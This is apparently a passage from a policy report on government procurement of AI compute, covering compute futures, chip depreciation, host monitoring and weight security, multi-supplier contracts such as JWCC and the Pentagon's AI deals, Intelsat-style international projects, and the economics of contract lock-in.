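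Buyers can also offer one price for new chips and a lower price for more hours on old ones. This avoids much of the problem of comparing unlike units, because each buyer decides how many old chips are worth one new chip. The exchange still has to define what it is selling. Buyers tend to think about how much text a model can process, while sellers think about clusters and hours, according to Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market*. Milgrom told Upstarts that his team had found a suitable unit, but he would not describe it in detail. In September 2025 the partners hinted that their market would open soon but gave no date. Another company, Compute Exchange, told Upstarts that it had already held its own auction.

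### How far compute futures had got by late 2026

A futures contract lets a buyer fix a price in advance. In August 2026, CME Group (2026), the largest operator of futures exchanges, announced contracts on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. Each contract would represent a month's rent, and trading would begin on 5 October if regulators approved.

The CFTC published its request for comment ten days later, asking, among other things, whether cloud companies could manipulate a price index by changing the rates they advertise. Terry Duffy, CME's chief executive, objected to the long review because Kalshi, a prediction-market company, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). CME then missed its October date (Campbell, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). The CFTC had received more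 than 100 responses by late October (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). On 18 November, other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

Futures would help an agency keep to its budget. Suppose it plans to rent 1,000 B200s for a month next year and buys futures at $5 an hour per chip, which fixes the cost at $3.65 million. If the index rises to $7, the rent rises to $5.11 million, but the futures pay $1.46 million, which covers the increase. If the agency's own provider charges $8 while the index stands at $7, the agency must pay another $730,000. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* warns of this kind of mismatch, because prices vary with chip, location and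 contract terms. CME's index follows on-demand rentals, according to CME Group's announcement of May 2026. Big buyers negotiate privately, so the mismatch could be large for them.

The CFTC expects most compute futures to pay out in cash at first. If the provider turned the agency away, it would still get its $1.46 million but would have no chips. Oil buyers can usually spend such a payment on oil from another seller, but in a shortage of large clusters, the agency may not be able to buy compute elsewhere. An agency running a safety service therefore also needs reserved capacity or a second provider.

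### Chips lose value within years

Power stations built in the 1920s and 1930s lasted 40 to 50 years, and fibre-optic cables from the 1990s still carry internet traffic. The public kept using this infrastructure after the companies that built it failed. Kshirsagar doubts that AI will leave a similar legacy, because he puts the useful life of a chip at one to three years. He argues that if the market crashed in 2027, a data centre full of two-year-old H100s would be comparatively worthless.

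Chips seem to last longer than that, at least during a shortage. H100 rents were still rising in 2026, four years after the chip's launch, and Anthropic took on a large number of H100s that May. Owners will still want to replace old chips wherever electricity is scarce. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB200 does 2.53 times the work of an H100 for 1.44 times the power. A data centre that cannot get a bigger grid connection could therefore do about 76 percent more work by replacing its H100s with GB200s.

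A public cluster's share of the industry's computing power also shrinks quickly. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a government that bought 1 percent of this year's chips would own computing power equal to only 0.06 percent of that sold in three years' time. Governments that want to own lasting assets would do better to invest in sites, buildings and grid connections, and to rent the chips or plan to replace them.

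*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This can happen even while chip rents rise, because better models and software get more out of each hour of chip time. It also makes misuse cheaper. If a harmful task needs $1 million of computing today and its cost falls at the same rate, it will need about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after. A host that watches only its biggest customers would soon miss this misuse. Electricity companies have no comparable problem, because a kilowatt-hour can do about as much harm or good this year as it could last year.

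### What a host can see and stop

Electricity companies can disconnect customers, but usually only for reasons such as unpaid bills, and a regulator enforces the rules. SpaceX can end either of its big contracts on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. Smaller customers may get less warning. Upstarts Media reports that some startups signed contracts for chips and then lost the chips to higher bidders.

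Some factories pay less for electricity because they let the supplier cut them off during shortages. Salmon expects data centres to sell compute in a similar way. Data centres now promise 99.999 percent availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A cheaper service might promise 98 percent, which allows about a week. That would suit research that can wait, but operators of services that monitor for misuse should pay for the more reliable kind.

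The power to disconnect can also protect the public. If someone is using a model to attack computer networks, the host can stop the attack by switching off the machines. Whether the host notices the attack depends on what it sells. A company that rents out only chips knows who the customer is, how much power the chips use and how much data goes in and out. It can often tell whether the chips are training a model or running one, because a model serving the public constantly exchanges data with users. It normally cannot tell whether those users are asking for recipes or for help making weapons. A company that sells access to a model can read the requests and answers, so it can block one user without cutting off the others.

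Telephone networks are a closer comparison than electricity. A phone company can see who called whom without listening, and it can listen if the law and its equipment allow. Contracts for AI services need similar rules about who may read what, and for what purpose. When an agency rents bare chips to run a model for the public, it has to monitor for misuse itself, because the company hosting the chips mostly cannot.

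### Guarding something that can be copied

Electricity theft eventually shows up as a mismatch between meter readings, but copying model weights creates no such mismatch because the original stays in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in a little over two hours.

The host could slow the same theft by limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, the theft would take about three months, giving the security team far more time to notice. The limit has to leave room for the model's normal answers, so it works best for models with few users, such as one that a government is testing before release. It does not prevent someone from physically stealing a disk that holds the weights.

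Telecoms companies dealt with copying partly through encryption, which lets them carry messages they cannot read. A host can store encrypted model weights in the same way, but chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who controls the machines may then be able to read them. Confidential computing, which Nvidia has offered on its AI chips since the H100, decrypts data only inside a protected part of the hardware, making it much harder for the host's staff to spy on it. The customer still has to trust the chip's designer, and should hold the encryption keys itself.

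Contracts give weaker protection. Under its agreement with SpaceX, Google keeps the rights to its models and data. That would help Google sue over a theft, but only after Google had discovered the theft some other way.

### When the supplier is also a competitor

SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus II, one of the sites where it rents chips to Anthropic, according to the filing quoted by Willison (2026). SpaceX told investors that it could take the capacity back for its own projects if needed. To run Claude there, Anthropic has to load the model's weights, its most valuable asset, onto machines in a competitor's building.

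Arrangements like this are common. According to Epoch AI, cloud partners own virtually all the compute that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Anthropic rents some of its compute from Google, which makes the rival Gemini models and rents compute from SpaceX. Telecoms regulators have dealt with a similar problem in disputes over net neutrality, the principle that network owners should not favour their own services over rivals' services. The comparison holds for unfair treatment, but a cloud provider may also store its rivals' most valuable secrets, which a broadband company does not usually do.

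Competition also complicates safety testing. If a government evaluator rented Google's cloud to test Gemini, Google might be able to tell from its records when the tests ran and how much computing they used. It could then guess what the evaluator was testing most heavily. Evaluators should run sensitive tests on machines that the developer under test does not control, even if those machines cost more.

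### Models that change and models that refuse

Electricity suppliers deliver a standard voltage and cannot upgrade it in a way that breaks customers' appliances. A company that sells access to an AI model can retrain it, change its hidden instructions or run it at lower precision to save money, while keeping the same product name. A safety test of the old version may reveal little about the new one.

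Water is a better comparison here. In 2014 Flint, Michigan, switched to river water without treating it to prevent corrosion, and the new supply reacted with old pipes and carried lead into the drinking water. Similarly, a model update that is harmless for most customers could make an agency's own safety filter miss things it used to catch. Water companies manage this risk by sampling continuously. An agency can run a fixed set of tests every week, and its contract can require a dated version of the model and notice before any change.

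Electricity has no close equivalent to an AI model's refusals. A circuit breaker cuts the power based on the load, whatever the appliance is for, but a developer can train a model to refuse requests because of their purpose. This protects the public when someone asks for help with a weapon. It also gives the developer a say in how customers use the product after paying for it, which led to the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

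Refusals can mislead evaluators as well. A model that refuses to help design a pathogen may still be capable of it, and someone who stole the weights could retrain it to answer. To find out what the model can do, an evaluator needs a version that doesn't refuse, which only the developer can provide if it has kept the weights to itself.

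## How can compute be divided among several private providers?

A government that wants more than one supplier of compute can approve several companies and have them compete for each order, give each company a fixed share of the work, or pay for part of a site that private investors build and run. All of these take more effort to manage than a contract with a single company, and the Pentagon's first large cloud contract shows why a buyer might prefer to have only one supplier.

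### One winner

In 2018 the US Department of Defense invited bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over up to ten years. A single company would win the whole contract and host about 80 percent of the department's applications. Most of the industry had recommended choosing several companies, and Oracle challenged the single-winner design. GAO, which rules on disputes over federal contracts, set out the department's reasoning in *Oracle America, Inc* (2018).

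The contracting officer expected a single award to bring a better price and lower administrative costs. She also thought it safer, because security within one cloud is largely standard and automatic, while staff have to configure each connection between clouds by hand. A mistake at either end of a connection can let an attacker in. A deputy director of the department's digital service testified that working with one vendor would already occupy many of the department's technical experts, and that the department lacked the expertise to work with several at once.

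JEDI required bidders to have three data centres at least 150 miles apart, so that a fire or a local power cut would not stop the service. But this does not help if the company that owns the data centres fails, raises its prices or has a dispute with its customer.

Congress has told the Department of Defense to prefer several winners, and a single award of this kind above about $100 million needs a written justification. The department justified a single award for its JEDI cloud contract under an exception for contracts that set fixed prices for specific tasks. The Court of Federal Claims found that the exception did not fit, because JEDI would also cover services that had not been invented yet and so could not be priced in advance. Oracle still lost its challenge because it could not meet a security requirement that the department would have imposed however many winners it chose. The Federal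 Circuit upheld the result in *Oracle America Inc. v. United States* (2020).

Microsoft won JEDI, and Amazon challenged the award. The Defense Department cancelled the contract in July 2021, nearly two years after choosing Microsoft, according to PilieroMazza's *DOD Cancels $10 Billion JEDI Contract, Takes New Direction on Cloud Procurement*. Officials blamed changes in technology and in the department's needs, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Cancels JEDI Cloud Contract* (2021). The single-winner design probably contributed to the delay, because a company that loses a ten-year contract has little to gain by waiting for the next one.

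### Several approved suppliers

In December 2022, the Defense Department awarded JEDI's replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), to four companies (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*). Each company has its own contract, and the four share a ceiling of $9 billion, according to ITPro's *Tech giants to share $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract*. The contracts give the companies the right to compete for orders, and the department decides later how much to buy and from whom.

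By 2026 the department had placed 205 orders worth just over $7.2 billion, according to MeriTalk's *DISA’s Marshall Says Unified Cloud Marketplace Will Expand DOD Cloud Access*. The average order was about $35 million, so losing one hurts a company much less than losing JEDI would have. The department can also send new work to whichever company makes the best offer.

Existing work is harder to move. GAO describes an order that an agency gave to Amazon without competition, explaining that no other JWCC company could move the agency's cloud systems without "operational risk". Four companies had won the right to compete, but the risk of switching left the agency with one realistic choice. In June 2026, the Department of the Navy instead placed an order with each of the four. It hoped to match each job to the most suitable cloud, keep working if one failed, and still get volume discounts.

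In September 2026, the department invited bids for a successor, a ten-year contract worth up to $21.6 billion and open only to the largest American cloud companies, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract*. Officials expect to choose the winners between July and September 2027. A separate contract will admit smaller providers, and companies with new technology will be able to start joining while they wait for security approval. That could help specialist AI firms, which might otherwise run out of money before the government could buy from them.

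India uses a list of approved suppliers to provide compute for researchers and start-ups. Under the government's IndiaAI Mission, companies bid to rent out chips, and the lowest bid for each type of chip sets a price that the others must match to join. Users choose among the approved providers, and the government pays up to 40 percent of the bill. The first round, in January 2025, brought in about 18,700 chips from ten companies. By the end of the year, the programme had about 38,000.

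Because users pay most of the cost, they have a reason to avoid waste and to leave a bad provider. Under the matching rule, though, a company that bids low gains little, because its rivals can copy the price and take much of the business. The government could correct this by giving the lowest bidder the first orders.

### The Pentagon's eight AI suppliers

The Pentagon relied on a single AI model, Anthropic's Claude, for its classified work until the two sides fell out over how the military could use it. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any model can fall behind its rivals (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

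On 1 May 2026 the department, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon to put AI on its classified networks. It added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists preventing "AI vendor lock" as one of the aims.

Not all eight of the department's companies could replace Claude, because they supply different things. OpenAI, Google, Reflection and SpaceX develop models, SpaceX through xAI, which is now part of the company (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are mainly cloud companies, and Nvidia mainly designs chips. If OpenAI withdrew, Oracle's data centres could not replace its model. OpenAI also depends on cloud partners for its computing, so a failure at one of these cloud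 companies could affect OpenAI as well.

*Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's announcement of the deals contained no prices, and that the Pentagon did not immediately answer a question about them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of the eight companies has a guaranteed amount of work.

New suppliers also need time before they can do useful work. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work. On 31 August it became available, along with Grok, on the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Google's Gemini had been the main model there until then. Moving classified work also took months.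 The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and about 90 percent of the work had moved by 10 September. So a backup supplier is far more useful if it already has security approval and handles some real work.

Michael said the change had gone well, and that some military users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He was opposing Anthropic in a lawsuit at the time, so his comparison deserves some caution. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, where staff could not build AI agents or connect the tools to their inboxes. Adding suppliers will not fix that unless the department also has people who can connect their products to its systems, and JEDI's planners thought such people were scarce.

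### Fixed shares and part-funded sites

A buyer can also guarantee each supplier a share of the work. Suppose an agency needs 100 units of compute a month, and one company charges £1,000 a unit while another charges £1,200. Buying everything from the cheaper company costs £100,000 a month, while a 70/30 split in its favour costs £106,000. The extra £6,000 keeps a second company in business, with trained staff and a working connection to the agency's systems.

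If the shares never change, neither company gains much by cutting its price or improving its service. The agency can restore some competition by giving the larger share each year to whichever company makes the better offer. Politics can also determine the shares. The European Space Agency (ESA) aims to give each member country's companies contracts roughly in proportion to what the country pays in. This makes governments more willing to contribute, but ESA may have to pass over the best supplier.

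In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five AI gigafactories, which are data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Company-led groups would build and run them. The EU would pay up to 17 percent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, the host countries would at least match its contribution, and private investors would pay the rest. If the EU and the host countries each paid 17 percent and computing time were divided in proportion to funding, public bodies would control about a third of it at each site.

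Public bodies could take that third in two ways. They could use 34,000 chips all year, which would suit testing and everyday services, or all 100,000 chips for about 124 days, which would suit a large training run. The contract should specify which, because the operator's private customers will often want the chips at the same time. A part-funded site gives public bodies a bigger machine than they could afford alone, but it does not give them a second supplier, so they would lose their share of the compute if the operator failed.

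### What spare capacity costs

Several suppliers protect a service only if the remaining ones can take over when one fails. Suppose n suppliers each provide an equal part of a total capacity K. After one fails, the buyer still has K(n − 1)/n. For that to cover the demand D, the buyer needs

K = D·n/(n − 1).

Suppose a buyer needs 100 units of compute and must still have them if it loses any one supplier. With two suppliers, each must be able to provide all 100 units, so the buyer needs 200 units of capacity in total. With five suppliers, it needs only 125, because any four can meet the demand by providing 25 units each.

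Using more suppliers reduces the spare capacity needed, but each one adds costs, such as security approval, contract management and software changes. The last column of the table assumes that these costs add up to the cost of 10 units of compute per supplier.

| Suppliers | Capacity needed | Spare capacity | Total cost, in units of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 220 |
| 3 | 150 | 50 | 180 |
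| 4 | 133 | 33 | 173 |
| 5 | 125 | 25 | 175 |
| 10 | 111 | 11 | 211 |

Four suppliers are cheapest here. If each supplier adds a fixed cost F, the cheapest number is generally close to 1 + √(D/F). Small agencies should therefore have fewer suppliers than large ones, because their fixed costs are large compared with what they buy. A single supplier would cost only 110, so protection against losing one adds at least 63 units, or 57 percent.

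The buyer must pay for more total capacity when the shares are unequal. If the largest supplier provides a share s of the capacity, the buyer needs a total of D/(1 − s) to still meet demand D if that supplier fails. With the 70/30 split, that comes to 333 units, because the smaller company must be able to meet the whole demand alone. A fixed split may therefore keep a second supplier in business without giving it enough capacity to replace the larger one.

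Most buyers can spend much less by deciding in advance which work has to keep running. Suppose 40 of the 100 units support urgent work, such as monitoring for misuse, and the other 60 support research that can wait. Two suppliers with 50 units each can then protect the urgent work without spare capacity, provided that either can pause its research and quickly take over the other's urgent work if the other fails.

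### Failures that suppliers share

The formula assumes that only one supplier fails at a time. If each of two suppliers is down 1 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime instead has a cause that affects both, they will be down together for about nine and a half hours a year, roughly ten times as long, even though neither has become less reliable.

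AI suppliers share many such causes. Two cloud companies may draw power from the same grid, use the same Nvidia chips or install the same security software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at organisations worldwide, and a second supplier did not help if its computers ran the same software.

Buying one developer's model through several clouds leaves a similar gap. If Amazon's cloud fails, an agency may still be able to reach Claude through Google's, but if Anthropic withdraws Claude or the government bans it, the agency loses the model on every cloud. Before it pays for a backup, a buyer should list the chips, software, power supply, network and model behind each service and check whether any services share them. It should also switch off one supplier occasionally to test whether the others can take over.

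### Work that divides easily and work that does not

Testing is easy to divide among providers. If an evaluator has 10,000 questions for a model, it can send half to each of two data centres and combine the answers, because no answer depends on another. It should run some of the same questions at both sites, since differences in software or numerical precision can change the results. Everyday use can be divided the same way, because each user's request can go to any site with a copy of the model.

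A large training run is much harder to divide because its chips have to keep exchanging results. Suppose two companies train a trillion-parameter model together, and their sites exchange one two-byte number per parameter after each step. Each site must send two terabytes, which takes 40 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second. If the arithmetic for each step takes 20 seconds, the chips spend two-thirds of their time waiting.

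Faster links and less frequent exchanges would both help. If the sites exchanged results once every 100 steps, the chips would wait only about 2 percent of the time, though the model may learn less from each step. Researchers at Google DeepMind published a method of this kind, DiLoCo, in 2023. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres that year, but it owned all of them and designed the chips and networks itself. Two rival companies would have to coordinate their hardware, software and schedules, and both would end up with the model's weights.

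A government that wants a very large training run will therefore usually need one operator for that run. It can still divide the work over time by holding a new competition for each run, and it can hire other companies to test the finished model.

### More sites to attack

Spreading a service over several sites makes a complete breakdown less likely, because every site would have to fail at once. It also makes theft of the model's weights more likely, because a thief needs to succeed at only one site. If each site has a 2 percent chance per year of having its copy of the weights stolen, and the risks are unrelated, the chance of a theft from at least one of five sites is nearly 10 percent per year.

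The Pentagon made a related argument for JEDI when it warned about the connections between clouds, but it later accepted that risk with JWCC. An agency hosting ordinary models can reasonably do the same, because its biggest worry is usually an interruption. For a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, theft would be far more serious than a few hours of downtime. The agency could run such a model at one well-guarded site, store an encrypted copy at another and hold the decryption key itself. Service would take longer to resume after a breakdown, but the weights would be in usable form at only one site.

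### Intelsat as a model for an international project

Several governments could also buy compute together, and some proposals for international AI projects copy Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), American officials disagreed in 1961 about who should own the satellites. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it expected legislation to be slow. The State Department wanted public ownership so it could negotiate with other countries, and the Justice Department feared a private monopoly.

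Congress compromised in 1962 by creating COMSAT, a private company under government influence. Telecoms companies and the general public each held half its shares, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat, which owned the satellites. COMSAT managed the system, and other companies competed for contracts to develop the technology. Members could own the ground stations in their own countries.

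Intelsat's member countries wanted work for their own industries. The agreement promised them contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their companies' price and quality were competitive. This gave countries a reason to invest without forcing Intelsat to buy inferior equipment.

The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions needed a further 12.5 percent from other members. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members could not agree within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so European countries could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

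Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited region by 1969. New agreements in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later weakened the organisation, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### An Intelsat for AI

The philosopher William MacAskill adapts this design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training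 runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. The project would own the resulting models, and members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside it.

The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Choosing the company would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half of the computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require six of the nine to agree.

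MacAskill mainly argues that a project with no close competitor could slow down or pause at dangerous moments, which companies in a race cannot easily do. Such a project would also have fewer copies of the most advanced models to guard. The switches and divided weights are meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once they had produced AGI. In return, the United States would share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips and chipmaking equipment.

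He supports the idea only tentatively. An international project could be slow, bureaucratic and prone to bad decisions, and involving more countries could make secrets harder to keep. The project might also concentrate too much power compared with well-regulated private companies. He expects many of the details to be wrong.

Half of the compute would be in the United States, so the project would need twice as much as it normally uses to carry on after losing the American sites. A very large training run would be hard to spread across nine countries, so the most important work might still happen in the United States. Dividing the encrypted weights protects them only in storage, and a government that controlled the building might still be able to copy them while the model was running. The switches also create a risk if any one founder can use them. If each of the nine had a 1 percent chance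 per year of causing a shutdown by mistake or after a hack, the combined chance would be nearly 9 percent per year.

The project could also reduce competition among its suppliers. Because it would be almost the only customer for the most advanced training, a company that lost the contract would have little reason to keep its team together. By the next contract, the winner might have no serious rival. Guaranteeing a smaller share to a second company would cost more, but it would make the first one easier to replace.

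### Open investment in private companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave AGI development to private companies. In his model, open global investment, one or more corporations develop AGI within rules set by a government, and people and governments around the world can buy shares. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) adds stronger corporate governance, protection against expropriation and any international agreements that prove useful. Bostrom regards the present system as an imperfect version of the model.

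Bostrom argues that his model is more inclusive and more practical than one based on Intelsat, and fits better with people's incentives, especially if AGI arrives soon. Governments would not need to create a new organisation in a hurry. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* also cites his argument that the model relies on property rights, which countries have long tested. Bostrom does not have great confidence in the model and offers it mainly for comparison.

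Shares would spread profits more widely than control. A country with 5 percent of an American AI company would receive 5 percent of its dividends, but it could not shut down a data centre in Texas. It would depend on American courts and regulators to protect its investment and its safety. Founders and early investors would also make enormous gains, which may seem unfair to people who think these companies have made the world more dangerous. The host government could tax those gains heavily, as long as it did not confiscate them.

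A country could also combine investment with the other designs. It could buy shares in a developer for the income and separately pay for reserved computing at a site on its own territory. It could then keep its safety services running there if the developer or the developer's home government cut off access.

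## How do long-term contracts create lock-in?

An agency that rents chips by the month can leave at the end of any month, but the provider can also choose then to rent the chips to someone else. A five-year contract protects each side from the other leaving, but it also binds both after prices, technology or the agency's needs have changed.

### Why both sides want long terms

A cloud company has to pay for chips, buildings and power connections before it earns any rent, and it usually borrows the money. Its lenders worry that rents will fall before it has repaid them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how specialist cloud companies deal with this by signing a customer for four or five years and borrowing for the same period. The loan is cheaper if one of the largest cloud companies signs as the customer and resells the capacity to an AI developer, because lenders trust it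 to pay.

Buyers want long contracts because they fear there will be no capacity left to rent. In early 2026, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Even an order for 64 of Nvidia's older H100 or H200 chips was hard to fill, and half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked had sold out. AI developers dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, which often cover 24,000 to 48,000 chips or more. These developers also influence the site's design, including its networking and storage, which can make the site less suitable for the next tenant.

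### How one side can hold up the other

The standard account of hold-up is Klein, Crawford and Alchian's *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). In their example, a printer installs a press for one publisher. The printer needs $5,500 a day to cover the cost of buying and running the press, and the publisher agrees to pay that. The only other interested publisher would pay $3,500.

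Once the press is in place, the first publisher can threaten to leave unless the price falls to just above $3,500 a day. The printer will give in, because running the press costs only $1,500 a day and no one else will pay more than the publisher's offer. The publisher can therefore take almost $2,000 a day that the printer was counting on to pay for the press. A printer who expects this will not buy the press without some protection, such as a long contract.

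The provider risks losing the difference between what its customer pays and what the next-best customer would pay. For standard chips in a shortage, that difference is close to zero. It could be very large for a data centre built to one government's security rules, since few other tenants would pay for the extra guards and thicker walls.

Long contracts can also cause hold-up, because they fix some terms and leave others open. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus 17.6 percent. Klein and colleagues argue that Fisher then used inefficient methods, which raised the price, and refused to build its plants near General Motors' factories. General Motors bought the rest of the company in 1926. Coase later examined the historical records and concluded that Fisher had not held up General Motors, so the case is more useful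 as an illustration of hold-up than as evidence of it.

Paul Joskow provided stronger evidence in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (1987), a study of nearly 300 contracts between American coal suppliers and electricity companies. Some power stations stand next to a mine, so neither side can easily trade with anyone else. Contracts for these stations ran more than a decade longer than otherwise similar ones. Contracts were also longer in the West, where buyers had fewer mines and railways to choose from, than in the East, where many mines sold similar coal.

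Governments buying AI services could follow the same pattern, with long contracts for purpose-built sites and short ones for standard chips. Cloud companies will often ask for five-year contracts anyway because of their loans. A government can weaken the case for a long contract by paying for the specialised building and power connection itself, so that the provider only has to finance the chips.

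### When the winner asks for better terms

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more, such as a town's water supply. Governments usually regulate such firms to stop them from overcharging. In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), Harold Demsetz argued that an auction could keep prices down instead. If several firms compete for the right to serve the town, and the town picks the one that promises customers the lowest price, that price should be close to cost. This works only if there are enough bidders and they do not collude.

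Williamson replied in 1976 with the case of Oakland, California, which had held a competition for its cable television franchise. Focus Cable won in 1970 by offering basic service for $1.70 a month, less than half the next-lowest bid of $3.48. Construction then fell behind schedule and went over budget, and the company asked for easier terms. The city agreed rather than try to replace the company, which would have meant further delay, a likely lawsuit and an argument over what the cables already in the ground were worth.

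Williamson argued that an auction is competitive only once. By the time the contract comes up for renewal, the winner has equipment in place and knows the job, so its rivals no longer compete on equal terms. Mark Zupan later found that American cities had replaced the existing cable company in only seven of 3,516 renewal decisions. The low number suggests that the threat of replacement was weak, although some companies may have deserved to keep their franchises.

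In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004), J. Luis Guasch measured how often governments and winning bidders renegotiate their contracts. He studied more than 1,000 concessions (long contracts to run public infrastructure) granted in Latin America and the Caribbean between 1985 and 2000.

| Sector | Concessions renegotiated |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 9.7% |
| Transport | 54.7% |
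| Water and sanitation | 74.4% |
| All sectors, including telecoms | 30% |

The average renegotiation came 2.2 years after the award, although many of the contracts were meant to last for decades. Operators asked for 61 percent of the renegotiations, governments asked for 26 percent, and the two sides jointly began the rest.

Governments and operators renegotiated 46 percent of the concessions awarded by competitive bidding, but only 8 percent of those negotiated directly with one company. Competition may encourage firms to bid too low and ask for more later. The direct deals may also have been so generous that companies had no reason to ask for more. Regulators seem to reduce renegotiation. The rate was 17 percent where a regulator existed at the time of the award and 61 percent where none did, though countries with regulators may also have written better contracts.

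The problem persists in newer programmes. The United States has set aside more than $42 billion to extend broadband to rural areas. The Technology Policy Institute's *BEAD's Bidding for Broadband* quotes a former state official who wrote that some applicants were counting on further federal subsidies to cover their running costs. The institute concludes that no one has found a complete solution, even in theory, and that competition after the award is the best protection.

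An agency buying AI services should be suspicious of a bid far below the others, especially for a service it could not easily move to another provider. It should ask how the bidder will make money in the third year.

### How exit penalties keep out cheaper rivals

A provider can also make leaving expensive by writing a penalty into the contract. In *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (1987), Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton explained why a buyer might willingly sign such a contract even though it keeps out better suppliers.

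Their example also applies to chip-hours. Suppose a chip-hour is worth $4 to an agency and costs its current provider $2 to supply. A rival may appear later, with a cost per chip-hour that is equally likely to be anything from zero to $4.

Without a long contract, the agency's gain depends on the rival's cost, which has a 50 percent chance of being below $2. If it is, competition brings the price down to $2 and the agency gains $2. Otherwise, the current provider charges the full $4 and the agency gains nothing. On average, the agency gains $1.

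Now the provider offers a price of $3, with a $2 penalty if the agency buys elsewhere. The agency gains $1 for certain, so it has no reason to refuse. But a rival must charge $1 or less to win the business, because the agency would also have to pay the penalty. A rival with a cost of $1.50 stays out, even though its cost is lower than the current provider's.

The provider's average profit rises from $1 to $1.25. Part of the increase comes from rivals with very low costs, which still enter but have to cut their prices to cover the agency's penalty. The agency is no worse off. The losses fall on the rivals and on society, because the higher-cost supplier sometimes provides the computing.

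Take-or-pay contracts are more extreme because the agency owes the full $3 whether or not it uses the chips. Switching saves it nothing, so a rival would have to supply the same chip-hour free to win the business. Rivals can then compete only for what the agency needs beyond the minimum it has committed to buy. Some penalty is reasonable when a provider has built something specially for the buyer, but it should shrink as the provider recovers its investment.

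### What a fixed price costs over five years

Suppose an agency agrees to pay $3 per chip-hour for five years. The table shows that price in each year alongside market prices that start at $3 and then either fall 30 percent or rise 20 percent a year.

| Year | Fixed price | Market falls 30% a year | Market rises 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 2 | $3.00 | $2.10 | $3.60 |
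| 3 | $3.00 | $1.47 | $4.32 |
| 4 | $3.00 | $1.03 | $5.18 |
| 5 | $3.00 | $0.72 | $6.22 |
| Total | $15.00 | $8.32 | $22.32 |

For 1,000 chips running around the clock, the contract costs $131.4 million. That is $58.5 million more than the market price if rents fall, and $64.2 million less if they rise. If these were the only two possibilities, the agency would expect to pay less under the fixed price unless it thought a fall was more than about 52 percent likely.

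The provider, by contrast, worries about losing the contract. Each chip earns $131,400 over five years under the contract, but would earn only about $72,900 if the provider rented it out at falling market prices. A provider that needed $90,000 per chip to repay its loans and run the site would go bankrupt without the contract.

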